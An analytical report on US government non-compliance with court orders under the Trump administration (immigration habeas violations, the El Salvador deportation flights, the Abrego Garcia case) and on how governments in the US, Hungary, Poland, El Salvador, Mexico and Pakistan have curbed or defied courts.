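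The 31 lawsuits don't include habeas corpus petitions from individual immigration detainees. *Tracking the Historic Rise of Habeas Cases Filed by Detained Immigrants* (Talbot, Rebala and Astudillo, 2026) counted 100,793 of these between January 2025 and December 1, 2026. Judges often respond with small, urgent orders, such as requiring the government to justify the detention within a few days, hold a bond hearing, or keep the detainee in the state.

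The longest list of habeas orders that the government has broken comes from Lawfare, a legal website. Pompilio and Wittes (2026), in *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders*, took cases from news reports and lists compiled by judges, and used an AI model to write programs that searched court dockets for more. A person then checked each case and included it only if a judge had found that the government had not fully followed a specific order. The list grew from 300 cases in April 2026 to 1,444 by December (Pompilio 2026, *1,444 Cases*). Better searching explains some of the increase, since Pompilio found 56 more cases within four days of publishing the first list.

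Just Security, a law and policy journal, keeps a broader record of judges' complaints about the government. It published the latest version, *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026), in October. The totals in the table come from the 4th edition (2026). A judge in New Jersey made the government review its own record, and the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE and immigration judges refuse to comply with habeas orders* reports the result.

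| Source | What it counts | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanawala | Lawsuits, excluding individual immigration petitions, in which a trial judge ruled that the government was violating an order | To April 2026 | At least 31 |
| Just Security | Cases, excluding the wave of habeas petitions, in which judges raised concerns about non-compliance | To March 2026 | 34 |
| Just Security | Immigration habeas cases with non-compliance | To June 2026 | At least 740 |
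| Pompilio | Immigration habeas cases in which a judge found a broken order | To December 2026 | 1,444 |
| Immigration Policy Tracking Project | Violations the government admitted in New Jersey | December 2025 to February 2026 | 52, across 547 cases |

Pompilio's total is 1.4% of all the habeas cases, but the New Jersey review found 9.5 violations per 100 cases. A judge there later called that review incomplete. Some violations that officials admitted in New Jersey weren't on the case's docket, so lists based on dockets probably miss many. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because one case can involve several violations and many petitions never lead to an order. New Jersey may also have been worse than most places.

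The violations vary greatly in seriousness. In 143 of Lawfare's first 300 cases, the government failed to file a document on time, sometimes by only an hour. In 110 it failed to release someone on time, and in 49 it moved a detainee out of the district despite an order not to. In one Minnesota case, officials moved a man about four hours after the judge issued such an order. In eight cases the government deported someone a judge had told it to keep in the country. Pompilio and Wittes found that judges almost always obtained compliance in the end, usually by threatening contempt, but rarely punished anyone or even learned who was responsible.

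Patrick Schiltz, who was chief judge in Minnesota during the winter's immigration crackdown, compiled one of the best-known lists of cases in which the government broke court orders. Reason (2026) reports that he cut his first list to 66 cases after a review and then added 77 more. By then he had identified 210 broken orders. In January he ordered Todd Lyons, the acting director of ICE, to appear in person and explain why a detainee had not been given a bond hearing or released. ICE released the man, and Schiltz cancelled Lyons's appearance. In September Schiltz said that "most, if not all" of the non-compliance was due to incompetence.

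That judgment carries weight because the judge was so critical of the government, but it doesn't fit everything that has happened since. In Colorado, lawyers documented at least 18 cases in which ICE obeyed a release order by walking a detainee out of the gates, then immediately arrested the person again. Missed emails can't explain these re-arrests. In November Judge Charlotte Sweeney ordered the head of ICE's Denver office to appear, and officials told her they had ended the practice.

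### The flights to El Salvador

On March 15, 2025, the administration was sending Venezuelans it accused of gang membership to a prison in El Salvador under the Alien Enemies Act. James Boasberg, the chief federal trial judge in Washington, issued a temporary restraining order against the transfers and said in court that the planes must turn around. Two planeloads of men covered by the order went to El Salvador anyway. The men spent four months in the prison, where guards regularly beat them, according to their lawyers in the Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026).

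The Justice Department says it did not violate the order "as it was best construed". In April 2025 the Supreme Court lifted the order because the men had sued in the wrong court. Boasberg still found probable cause for criminal contempt, since a party must obey an order until a higher court lifts it. He then tried to find out who had decided to complete the transfers.

The government named Kristi Noem, then the Secretary of Homeland Security. But Erez Reuveni, a lawyer whom the Justice Department later fired, said that Emil Bove, a senior official there, had warned colleagues before the flights that they might have to respond to a judge's order with an obscenity. Bove, now an appeals court judge, denies this, according to *Trump sweating as court appears likely to pave the way* (Lynch, 2026).

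In April 2026 a divided panel of three appeals judges ordered Boasberg to end his contempt inquiry. The full D.C. Circuit reheard the case on September 29. Brett Shumate of the Justice Department argued that prosecutors, not judges, investigate crimes. Law360's *DC Circ. Weighs Limits On Boasberg's Contempt Inquiry* reports that he said Boasberg should refer Noem for contempt and move on. Most of the judges seemed inclined to let the inquiry continue, and Judge Michelle Childs suggested that Noem "might be a sacrificial lamb". The court had not ruled by early December.

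There is a reasonable argument for Shumate's position. Criminal contempt is a punishment, and a judge is not the ideal person to look for suspects when officials may have broken his own order. But the prosecutors have an even worse conflict of interest, because they work for the department whose senior officials are under suspicion. Lederman (2026), in *Chief Judge Boasberg’s Contempt of Court Inquiry Involving Blanche and Bove*, argues that the April panel effectively condoned a plan by those officials to disable judicial review. The courts have spent more than 18 months arguing about whether a judge may ask who made the decision.

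### Kilmar Abrego Garcia

Abrego Garcia fled gang violence in El Salvador at 16 and reached the United States in 2012. In 2019 an immigration judge barred the government from sending him back, finding that he would probably face persecution there. Officials deported him to El Salvador anyway in March 2025, as Balls & Strikes' *The Trump Justice Department Is Way Too Comfortable Violating Court Orders* (2026) recounts.

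Reuveni, who represented the government, admitted in court that the deportation was a mistake. The Justice Department suspended him the next day. *What Happens When Courts Can't Trust the Executive Branch?* (Rozenshtein, 2025) reports that the Attorney General accused him of failing to "zealously advocate on behalf of the United States".

Judge Paula Xinis ordered the government to bring Abrego Garcia back. On April 10 the Supreme Court agreed that the government had to "facilitate" his release from custody in El Salvador, but told Xinis to clarify the rest of her order with due regard for the president's control of foreign affairs. The government then disputed what "facilitate" meant. Officials gave non-answers when Xinis asked for progress reports. She also ordered them to produce evidence, and found that they refused wilfully and in bad faith.

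The government brought him back in June 2025, but to face criminal charges. It later tried to deport him to a third country. In that dispute, Xinis concluded that one government witness's lack of knowledge was "planned and purposeful". After he won a habeas ruling, the government tried to detain him again, and the court found that this violated at least the spirit of the ruling.

The case of Kilmar Abrego Garcia is probably the closest the administration has come to defying the Supreme Court, which ordered it to "facilitate" his release from custody in El Salvador. But the administration never told the justices that it would refuse, and it returned him to the United States about two months later. The vague word "facilitate" let it delay, much as "all deliberate speed" let Southern school districts delay after *Brown*.

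Judges whom Trump appointed have also had trouble getting the government to obey them. One of them, Stephanie Gallagher, found the government in contempt in September 2026 over E.L.A., the asylum seeker it deported twice. ABC News reports that the deportations violated three court orders.

### Getting around the Supreme Court

In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the broad tariffs Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets presidents restrict foreign transactions in an emergency. The Court held that the law did not authorise tariffs. In July Trump used other laws to put new tariffs on about 60 countries.

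In August Trump signed new orders on birthright citizenship, although the Court had ruled against him on that subject too. His officials also told Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, that he was again considering firing her. Legal experts quoted in *Trump's court workarounds push limits but are within legal bounds, experts say* (2026) thought such moves were neither illegal nor unconventional.

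The president could, at least in principle, replace the tariffs without disobeying the court. Congress has passed several tariff laws with different conditions, and a ruling that one doesn't apply leaves him free to use another if he meets its conditions. The ruling still constrained him, because he had to justify the new tariffs under laws he had previously chosen not to rely on. But importers who had won their case in February were paying tariffs again by the end of the summer.

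The government did not need a new legal basis to keep building the White House ballroom, because the lower courts that found the construction unlawful kept pausing their orders during appeals. Chief Justice John Roberts paused one as well. Siegel (2026), in *Trump and Robert Moses*, writes that crews of 250 people kept building in the meantime. At the end of August the Supreme Court ended the lawsuit on a technicality, although Roberts wrote that the project was "likely unlawful". Jouvenal (2026), in *Trump keeps losing in court*, a Washington Post report of November 22, expects the ballroom to be finished before any court can stop it.

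Courts usually pause an order to prevent harm that they couldn't undo if the government won its appeal. But pausing an order that halts construction can let the government finish a building it would have to stop constructing if it lost. The ballroom orders were not in force, so the government did not violate them, and a count of violations would not include the case.

Jouvenal also describes the government's plan to remake a public golf course in Washington. Government lawyers had told Judge Ana Reyes that they would notify her before work started. In October they abruptly gave notice, and crews bulldozed 400 trees over a holiday weekend. Reyes said she had "trusted you all not to do precisely what you have done".

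Jouvenal calls this approach a kind of legal jujitsu because it exploits the courts' slow pace, their preference for narrow rulings and their habit of trusting the executive. It works best when officials can finish something irreversible before a judge can react. Tariffs are easier to reverse because a court can order refunds.

### "Complying, appealing and winning"

The White House says it complies with "lawful court rulings" and that higher courts have overturned unlawful ones. Will Chamberlain of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, told Thanawala that officials were "generally complying, appealing and winning", and that they would be losing their appeals if they defied orders all the time.

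Some evidence supports Chamberlain. In 15 of the 31 lawsuits, a higher court let the policy go ahead, limited what the trial judge could do about the violation, or did both, so trial judges may sometimes have gone too far.

A successful appeal doesn't excuse earlier disobedience. In December 2025 Judge Sunshine Sykes ruled against the policy of holding immigrants without bond. A senior Justice Department official insisted that the ruling was not binding, and the government continued to deny hearings around the country. Sykes issued an angry second ruling in February. An appeals court blocked it in March, finding that she had probably exceeded her authority by requiring hearings nationwide. The government may therefore have been right about the law, but for three months it judged the ruling itself instead of leaving that to an appeals court. The White House's promise to obey "lawful" rulings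 has the same problem if officials decide for themselves which rulings are lawful.

Critics say that higher courts are encouraging the administration to disobey trial judges. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in a June 2025 dissent that each time the Supreme Court "rewards noncompliance with discretionary relief", it erodes respect for the courts. An official who expects the higher courts to side with the government has little reason to obey a trial judge in the meantime.

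The appeals record is also a poor measure of how lawful the government's conduct is, because the government chooses which defeats to appeal. This selection effect makes winning look easier than it is.

### How *Trump v. CASA* narrowed the orders

The government can now comply with a court order while doing much less than before. Trial judges used to issue universal injunctions, which stopped the government from applying a policy to anyone, including people who had not sued. In June 2025, the Supreme Court held by 6 to 3 in *Trump v. CASA* that federal courts probably lack the power to do this. An injunction may go no further than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. The case arose from Trump's first executive order on birthright citizenship, but the justices did not decide at that stage whether the order was lawful.

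Suppose a policy unlawfully affects 1,000 people and 50 of them sue and win. Under a universal injunction, the government has to stop applying the policy to any of the 1,000. After *CASA*, it can obey all 50 orders and still apply the policy to the other 950.

There is a good argument for the *CASA* ruling. If any one of several hundred trial judges can block a national policy, opponents can sue in many courts and need to win in only one. Challengers can also still bring class actions, and the Court did not decide whether the Administrative Procedure Act lets judges set aside an agency's rule for everyone.

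For immigration detainees, though, winning relief one person at a time has been slow and expensive. In February 2026 Judge Joseph Goodwin of West Virginia noted that the government kept detaining people without bond hearings even after repeatedly losing in court there. This resembles nonacquiescence. Goodwin warned that he might fine people or hold them in contempt, including state officials who helped run the jails.

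### Judges who no longer trust the government

Under the presumption of regularity, courts normally assume that officials have done their duty properly and are giving their real reasons, unless there is clear evidence otherwise. This can spare the government from handing over documents or having its account of the facts examined, and private litigants get no equivalent.

By March 2026, Just Security had found 90 cases in which judges distrusted the government's information or statements, not counting the many habeas petitions. Examples include misleading sworn declarations and an administrative record that a judge called a sham. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui wrote that "Trust that had been earned over generations has been lost in weeks". Three months later, Judge Paul Friedman suggested that the president might have forfeited the courts' usual presumption that officials have acted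 properly.

The Supreme Court has moved a little in the same direction. In 2019 it rejected the first Trump administration's invented reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. Roberts wrote that judges need not show "a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free", and a judge quoted the line in 2026 when blocking the White House's press ban. In *Trump v. Cook*, the dispute over Lisa Cook's job, the Court let judges examine whether a president's stated reason for removing an official was a pretext. Just Security notes that the Court had previously been reluctant to let judges examine this kind of decision.

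Andrew Mergen, who spent three decades at the Justice Department, thinks the presumption urgently needs protecting, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Voice of DOJ experience makes case for ‘deference doctrine’* (2025). Courts would find it hard to work without it. If judges had to question officials under oath about every routine decision, they would have time for far fewer cases, and later administrations that told the truth would face the same questioning because this one was dishonest.

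Judges have responded by writing tighter orders. After finding 17 violations of orders not to move detainees out of New Jersey, Judge Michael Farbiarz began requiring ICE and government lawyers to swear that the right people had received the order, along with written legal advice to obey it. Before the 2026 midterm elections, Judge Xinis ordered the government to give 30 days' notice before activating a portal for citizenship lists. Voting rights groups feared that states would use the lists to remove eligible voters from the rolls. The retired judge Jeremy Fogel advises that judges now have to "anticipate every eventuality" (Hutzler, *‘Furious’ judges are tired of assuming Trump administration’s good faith*).

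Some judges have also scrutinized the government's lawyers. In November 2026, a judge barred a Justice Department lawyer from appearing again in a case, citing a "deliberate attempt to mislead the court". The judge also began reviewing the conduct of others (Goodman and Miller, 2026, *Judge Bars DOJ Attorney from Appearing in Case*).

### What this means for theories of obedience

The record only partly supports the theory that governments obey courts because they fear the voters, which predicts that they will be most careful in famous cases. The administration stopped collecting the original tariffs after a widely publicized ruling, while officials often broke orders protecting thousands of detainees whom few voters had heard of. But the El Salvador flights were front-page news, and officials still fought the judge at each step. Publicity may have helped Abrego Garcia get home, although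 it did not make the government cooperate with Judge Xinis.

As the coordination account predicts, the administration has mostly evaded rulings rather than openly defied them. It insists that it complied even over the flights. The habeas cases are especially hard to rally around because each judge sees only a few of them. Lawfare's list could help by showing people that the violations form a pattern and that other people know it too, though this effect has not yet been established.

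Insurance theory fits these events less well. Trump's party was about to lose control of Congress in the November midterms, yet the government bulldozed the golf course trees about three weeks before the vote. That may be because Trump himself cannot run again. If Republican legislators urged restraint, it had little visible effect.

The record best fits the idea that obedience depends on officials. The Justice Department suspended Reuveni for telling a judge the truth, and Fogel thinks nobody in the administration now gets into trouble for cutting corners with a court. The professional shame that Parrillo found among agency staff restrains them much less if their superiors reward disobedience. Judges have still had success when they required a particular official to appear in court. ICE released a man rather than send Lyons to court, and the Colorado re-arrests ended once the local director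 had to appear.

None of these theories explains incompetence well, because they all assume that somebody in the government decides whether to obey. If Schiltz is right, nobody decided to break most of the Minnesota orders. But the administration did decide to send thousands of agents into the state without enough lawyers to answer the judges, and it would probably have hired the lawyers first if it had feared the courts more.

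## How do governments punish courts, and do judges give way?

A government that keeps losing in court can attack the court itself, but this is a clumsy way to respond to a ruling. Whittington, in *Legislative sanctions and the strategic environment of judicial review*, points out that the US Congress can impeach judges, add new ones, cut their jurisdiction or budget, or let inflation erode their salaries, but none of these measures reverses the ruling that prompted them. They also weaken a court that might later have ruled in Congress's favor. Whittington therefore expects legislators to attack only if the harm from rulings they dislike exceeds the benefit of rulings they like plus the political damage from attacking. If the benefit is 5 and the political damage is 3, legislators would attack over a harm of 9 but not 7.

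### Removing jurisdiction

In November 1867 the army arrested William McCardle, a Mississippi newspaper editor who had attacked the military government Congress imposed on the defeated South. McCardle asked for habeas corpus, lost, and appealed to the Supreme Court under a law passed earlier that year. The justices heard the case in March 1868. Republicans feared the Court would strike down the military government, so Congress quickly repealed the part of the law that allowed the appeal, overriding President Andrew Johnson's veto. The justices put the case off for a year. In April 1869 they unanimously dismissed it in *Ex parte McCardle*, saying they could not inquire into Congress's motives.

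The justices had given up less than it seemed, because Congress had closed only one route to the Court, as Chief Justice Salmon Chase noted. Later that year, in *Ex parte Yerger*, they agreed to hear the case of another Mississippi prisoner, who had used an older route. The government handed him over to civilian authorities before the Court could rule on his military trial.

The Court has since become less willing to accept such laws, as it showed in *Boumediene*. In April 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop trial judges from blocking policies nationwide. Two months later the Supreme Court imposed much the same limit in *CASA*, but several justices had been criticising nationwide orders for years, so the bill probably had little influence on the decision.

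### Roosevelt's six extra justices

In 1935 and 1936 the Supreme Court struck down several of Franklin Roosevelt's main economic laws. He won re-election by a landslide in November 1936, but he had not appointed any justices because none had left in his first four years. On February 5, 1937, he asked Congress to let him appoint one extra justice for each sitting justice over 70, up to six. Six of the nine were over 70, so he could have added six supporters and turned a 6–3 defeat into a 9–6 victory.

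Seven weeks later, in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish*, the Court upheld Washington State's minimum wage for women by 5 to 4. Justice Owen Roberts voted with the majority, although less than a year earlier he had voted to strike down a similar New York law. People joked that this "switch in time" had saved the nine-member Court. In April and May the Court also upheld Roosevelt's labour law and Social Security.

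In *Did a Switch in Time Save Nine?*, Ho and Quinn (2010) tested whether Roberts really changed. They used a statistical model of all 334 divided cases from February 1932 to June 1941 to place the justices along a line, with those who often voted together close to each other. The model gives little weight to cases with unusual alliances. The table shows the simpler figures behind the model. Terms begin in October, so the 1936 term ran into the summer of 1937.

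| Term | Divided cases | Roberts voted with all three liberals | Roberts voted with all four conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 (part) | 12 | 75% | 25% |
| 1932 | 29 | 48% | 41% |
| 1933 | 27 | 37% | 52% |
| 1934 | 22 | 23% | 64% |
| 1935 | 28 | 18% | 68% |
| 1936 | 33 | 73% | 18% |

In the model, Roberts is between the centre and the conservatives before *Parrish* and indistinguishable from Louis Brandeis, one of the liberals, after it. The estimate of his new position is imprecise because only 21 divided cases came after *Parrish* in that term, but the estimated probability that he moved left is close to one.

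Roberts was not reacting to the plan when he voted in *Parrish*, though. The justices voted on December 19, 1936, and split 4–4 while the liberal Harlan Stone was ill. Roosevelt announced his plan seven weeks later, and the justices then held back their decision to avoid seeming to surrender. Ho and Quinn think Roberts most likely moved around the start of the term, soon after the election. The landslide may have influenced him, and politicians were already threatening the Court in other ways. Roberts's own explanation was that New York's lawyers had not asked the Court to overrule the relevant precedent, but that could hardly explain his votes across the whole term.

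### Why a Democratic Senate refused

Roosevelt's plan to add justices to the Supreme Court failed even though his party held more than three-quarters of the Senate. According to Braga (2019), many historians think it failed because Justice Roberts's switch had made it unnecessary. The switch must have helped defeat the plan, and so did the retirement of Willis Van Devanter, one of the four conservatives, which he announced on May 18. The same day, the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 10–8 against the bill, with seven Democrats voting against it.

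But the plan was in trouble before *Parrish*. Roosevelt had not mentioned it in his campaign or consulted his party's leaders. He claimed at first that elderly justices could not keep up with their work, but Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes refuted this in a letter that Senator Burton Wheeler, a Democrat, read to the committee. Republicans mostly kept quiet and let the Democrats fight each other. Some southern Democrats feared that Roosevelt's justices would rule against segregation. Others worried that a later president could pack the Court against them, as insurance theory would predict.

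Joseph Robinson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, was gathering votes for a weaker version when he died on July 14. Eight days later senators voted 70–20 to send the bill back to committee.

Roosevelt soon got the Court he wanted anyway. Vladeck counts a 7–2 majority sympathetic to the New Deal by the end of the next term in *The Switch in Time That Saved Nine*. By July 1941 Roosevelt had appointed eight of the nine justices to their seats. Roberts, whose shift to the left seems to have been temporary, was by then the most conservative justice. No president has tried to enlarge the Court since. Democrats in Congress proposed adding four seats in 2021 but never brought the bill to a vote.

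### Forcing judges to retire

Hungary's government combined several methods. *Judicial Independence and Court Curbing* (Versteeg 2026) describes how politicians changed the Constitutional Court's membership and jurisdiction after it had repeatedly ruled against them. Viktor Orbán's party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010. It enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15 and stopped it from reviewing most tax and budget laws. It then lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which forced out about a tenth of them. The European Court of Justice ruled in November 2012 that this was unlawful age discrimination, but by then other people held many of the jobs. A new law let the older judges return, but many took compensation instead.

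Poland's Law and Justice party took over the country's Constitutional Tribunal soon after winning power in 2015. In 2018 it lowered the Supreme Court's retirement age from 70 to 65, which would have removed 27 of the 72 judges. Małgorzata Gersdorf, the court's president, kept coming to work, saying the constitution protected her term until 2020. The European Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the law while the case continued, and within weeks parliament voted to reinstate the judges. The European court acted much sooner than it had in Hungary's case, before the Polish government could fill most of the posts.

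### Dismissing judges, or making them stand for election

In El Salvador, Nayib Bukele's allies won a two-thirds majority in the legislature and used it on their first day, May 1, 2021, to dismiss all five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber, who had ruled against his pandemic detentions. They removed the judges outright instead of using a retirement age to force them out. Police escorted the replacements into the court building that night. Protests were small compared with those in Pakistan after its president dismissed judges in 2007.

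Four months later the new judges ruled that Bukele could run for a second consecutive term, which lawyers had long thought the constitution forbade. The legislature also forced out judges over 60, about a third of the judiciary. Bukele won the 2024 election with about 85% of the vote, and in 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits.

After courts blocked several of President Andrés Manuel López Obrador's policies, Mexico's governing party, Morena, amended the constitution through Congress in September 2024 so that every judge would have to win an election. A judge ordered the government to withdraw the amendment from the official gazette, and López Obrador's successor, Claudia Sheinbaum, openly refused. Congress then amended the constitution again to stop courts from reviewing constitutional amendments. In November, seven of the Supreme Court's 11 justices wanted to strike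 down parts of the reform, but they needed eight.

About 13% of voters turned out for Mexico's first judicial elections, in June 2025. They chose a new Supreme Court and about half of the other federal judges. The remaining posts go to a vote in 2028 (Villarreal 2026, *Reforma judicial obliga a estados a cambiar sus leyes*). New rules for candidates took effect in June (Ruiz Rubio 2026, *Elecciones del Poder Judicial 2028*).

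In August 2026 a federal judge in Jalisco ruled the original reform unconstitutional because Congress had exceeded its powers and damaged judicial independence, as El Imparcial's *A casi un año de su entrada en vigor, un juez federal* (2026) reports. The ruling is unlikely to undo the reform, since any final appeal would go to justices who gained their seats through it.

Gómez (2026), in *Sheinbaum*, reports that President Sheinbaum says the elected judiciary is "much better" than the old one, partly because fewer suspects walk free immediately. José Ramón Cossío, a former Supreme Court justice, told Rodríguez (2026), in *A un año de elección judicial, ministros y jueces no se han*, that the new judges have yet to earn legitimacy and can earn it only through their rulings. Cossío's test seems fairer, because a president's approval is poor evidence that judges are independent.

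### Impeaching and suing American judges

In March 2025 President Trump called for the impeachment of James Boasberg, the judge who had tried to stop the flights to El Salvador. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that impeachment was not an appropriate response to disagreement with a ruling. Members of Congress have kept proposing it. In July 2026 Representative Abe Hamadeh began drafting articles of impeachment against Judge Sparkle Sooknanan, who had blocked the administration's voter verification system (Deese 2026, *Abe Hamadeh moves to impeach Judge Sparkle Sooknanan after SAVE ruling*). Such threats are not very credible, because conviction takes 67 senators, Republicans had 53, and the Senate has not removed a judge over rulings since it acquitted Justice Chase in 1805.

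In June 2025 the administration also sued all 15 judges of Maryland's federal trial court and the court's clerk, as Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States of America v. Russell* recounts. The court had ordered a brief, automatic pause in the deportation of any detainee who filed a habeas petition. The government could have appealed against the pauses in the ordinary way. Thomas Cullen, a Trump-appointed judge from Virginia, dismissed the case in August. Skene and Thanawala (2025) report that he called the suit "potentially calamitous", and ABA Journal's *Judge tosses US suit against federal judiciary in Maryland* reports that he said he could not license a "constitutional free-for-all".

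The Maryland judges won, but in December they replaced the order with one the Justice Department called "materially different". The department then asked the appeals court to end the case and erase Cullen's ruling (Bloomberg Law, *Trump DOJ Looks to Drop Lawsuit Against Maryland Federal Judges*), but the court refused to dismiss the case (Bloomberg Law, *Fourth Circuit Rejects Trump DOJ Bid To Drop Judges’ Lawsuit*, 2026). The judges may have rewritten their order under pressure, or just to improve it, since they had published a draft and invited comments. The lawsuit does not seem to have silenced them, because in April 2026 they asked the appeals court for a ruling that would deter similar suits (Lotshaw, *Maryland Judges Ask 4th Circ. To Rebuke Habeas Order Suit*, 2026).

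### Do judges strike down fewer laws under attack?

In *The Separation of Powers, Court Curbing, and Judicial Legitimacy*, Clark counted every bill to limit the courts' power that members of Congress introduced between 1877 and 2006. He compared each year's total with the number of federal laws the Supreme Court struck down the following year, adjusting for changes in the Court's membership and for whether the opposite party controlled Congress.

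On these estimates, the Court strikes down about half as many laws after a year with 25 such bills as after a year with none. It struck down 284 laws over the whole period, and the model predicts that it would have struck down another 143 if nobody had introduced any of the bills. An unpopular Court might attract more bills and also become more cautious for other reasons. Clark found much the same effect after accounting for public support, but had suitable data for only 32 to 50 of the years.

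The count also gives a bill that attracts no attention the same weight as Roosevelt's plan. Catalano (2025) objects that nearly all research of this kind treats every proposal as equally meaningful.

Segal, Westerland and Lindquist (2011), in *Congress, the Supreme Court, and Judicial Review*, used legislators' votes on the original laws to estimate how much the current Congress would support each one. They found that the justices did not seem to worry about Congress overriding their constitutional decisions, but were less likely to strike down laws when the Court was ideologically far from Congress. According to a review on Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship, the study measured this distance from the median justice to the nearer house of Congress. The review concludes that the justices fear retaliation against the Court itself.

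### A threat or a warning?

Most bills to curb the Court never even get a committee hearing, so Clark doubts that justices fear the bills themselves. He thinks justices see them as a sign that the public is turning against the Court, which would make future rulings harder to enforce. One of the three justices he interviewed said of members of the House, "They really have their finger on the pulse of the public."

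If Clark is right, justices should pay more attention to bills from a Congress that shares their politics. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that the Court has lost public support, and that either a hostile or a friendly Congress would always introduce bills if it had. A hostile Congress also introduces them half the time when the Court is still popular, to frighten it. Its bills should therefore raise the justices' estimate that they have lost support only to 33%. If a friendly Congress introduces bills against a popular Court just 5% of the time, its bills should raise the estimate to 83%. Justices who feared the measures themselves would worry more about the hostile Congress, which is more likely to pass them.

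Clark reports that the bills had a clear effect when the Court and Congress were on the same side and no statistically significant effect when they were opposed. This is weaker evidence of a difference than it seems, because his figures for a hostile Congress appear to include the separate effect of party disagreement. The estimate that isolates the difference between friendly and hostile Congresses is slightly in the opposite direction, though it is very imprecise.

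Segal and colleagues' results fit the fear of retaliation better, but justices who are ideologically far from Congress may also be far from the voters who elected it. Public opinion could therefore explain them too. The dispute is unresolved for the United States, where Congress rarely carries out its threats. In El Salvador, judges have seen the legislature dismiss their colleagues, so they can recognize the danger without relying on public opinion.

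### When an attack costs votes

A government that attacks a court may lose votes at the next election. In *The Costs of Court Curbing*, Driscoll and Nelson tested this with two kinds of experiment. In one, Americans read about a politician who wanted to weaken the Supreme Court, protect it, or do something harmless. In the other, they also learned the politician's party and views on other issues, as voters normally would. Compared with the harmless proposal, a proposal to weaken the Court reduced support for the politician five times as much among the third of people who most respected the Court as among everyone else.

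Even those people may not change their vote, because punishing their own party means helping a candidate they disagree with about nearly everything else. They might sit out the campaign instead. Attacking a court therefore does a leader the most political damage when the court has many devoted supporters and the leader's own voters have another candidate they could accept. Neither condition held for Bukele, who won easily.

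Poland shows that taking over a court can hurt a government at the polls years later. Law and Justice's vote share rose from 38% in 2015 to 44% in 2019, after four years of attacks on the courts. In October 2020, the Constitutional Tribunal it had taken over banned almost all abortions, and hundreds of thousands of people protested. The party's vote share fell to 35% in 2023, and it lost power to a coalition of its rivals. Inflation also hurt the party, and the courts were only one issue among many. But it seems to have lost more support over the abortion ruling than over how it had chosen the judges.

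After the election, judges appointed under the old system stayed in their posts, and President Andrzej Duda, a Law and Justice ally, blocked the new government's changes to the law. Karol Nawrocki, whom the party also backed, succeeded him in 2025 and has the same veto power. Since March 2024 the government has refused to publish the Tribunal's rulings because it says some of the judges were never lawfully appointed. Law and Justice also refused to publish the Tribunal's rulings in 2016, when it objected to the judges.

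## Can the public restore a court that a ruler has dismissed?

General Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president and head of its army, removed Chief Justice Iftikhar Chaudhry twice in 2007, and Chaudhry got his post back both times. Chaudhry's main supporters were lawyers, and their movement is one of the best tests of whether public protest can protect a court that has no force of its own.

### A hundred phone calls

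Chaudhry was an unlikely hero. After Musharraf seized power in 1999, he made judges swear loyalty to his emergency order in place of the constitution. Chaudhry took the oath and sided with him in the major political cases that followed. But after becoming chief justice in 2005, he began taking up cases on his own initiative, including some about people who had disappeared into secret detention. In 2007, Musharraf wanted another term as president while remaining army chief, and the Supreme Court would probably have to decide whether the constitution allowed it.

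On March 9, 2007, Musharraf summoned Chaudhry and, with intelligence chiefs present, pressed him to resign over alleged misconduct. Chaudhry refused. A council of senior judges suspended him the same day, and television channels repeatedly showed him surrounded by men in uniform.

Khan (2023), in *The Lawyers’ Movement in Pakistan*, interviewed 23 lawyers who led the protests. Muneer Malik, then president of the Supreme Court Bar Association, said he had hesitated to call for protests because Chaudhry was unpopular with senior lawyers and Malik might end up "looking like a fool". He spent ten hours phoning more than a hundred bar association presidents around the country. They all backed a strike, which began the next day.

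This was a small version of the coordination problem, and Malik could solve it quickly because the network already existed. Pakistan had nearly 200 local bar associations, about a dozen at the provincial High Court level, and a national one for Supreme Court lawyers. Members elected their leaders every year, so each president could speak for a known group and knew whom to call.

Minallah (2026), who marched as a lawyer and later became a Supreme Court justice, argues in *Why there is no lawyers' movement in Pakistan today* that live television coverage turned a professional dispute into a national cause. In May, viewers watched crowds greet Chaudhry's car on the road from Islamabad to Lahore. A week later they watched gun battles in Karachi, where dozens of people died as Musharraf's allies stopped Chaudhry from leaving the airport.

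Chaudhry's lawyer, Aitzaz Ahsan, had agreed to represent him only if Chaudhry made no political statements against Musharraf, warning that the other judges would otherwise abandon him. The 13 judges who heard the case were hostile at first and softened after the drive to Lahore. Then the government handed over an 800-page file of evidence without removing insulting intelligence reports about several of the judges. Ahsan went through the reports one by one in court. The crowds and the government's blunder both made it easier for the judges to reinstate Chaudhry, which they did on July 20. Musharraf accepted the ruling.

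### Why the judges joined

Scholars disagree about when lawyers and judges became allies. *Miscarriage of Chief Justice* (Ghias 2010) describes a "politics of reciprocity", in which judges protected the bar from Musharraf's government and lawyers then protected the judges. Khan thinks there was no alliance before March 2007. Much of the dispute concerns Muneer Malik's election in 2006, which he won only after the Supreme Court sent a contested result back to the lawyers' regulator, the Pakistan Bar Council. Malik and Ahsan told Khan that Chaudhry had been against them throughout and that other judges had forced that compromise.

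They were speaking a decade later and had reason to play up the lawyers' part. If they are right about Chaudhry's motives, Ghias is wrong about the intention behind the Court's decision. But Ghias could still be right about its effect, because the decision helped put an opponent of Musharraf in charge of the national association just before the crisis.

Kureshi (2022) argues more broadly in *Seeking Supremacy* that judges seek the approval of whoever controls their careers and reputations. In Pakistan's first decades, that was mainly the army. By the 2000s, judges largely controlled judicial appointments themselves, and more of them had studied in Pakistan, like most of the lawyers who appeared before them. As a result, judges came to care more about the bar's opinion than the generals'.

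Some of Kureshi's evidence comes from counting judgments. He finds, for example, that 39% of the Supreme Court's reported decisions on military privileges between 1990 and 1994 went against the military. In *Seeking Supremacy*, a review of the book, Tarar (2026) objects that this figure leaves out how strongly each judgment opposed the army and what was at stake.

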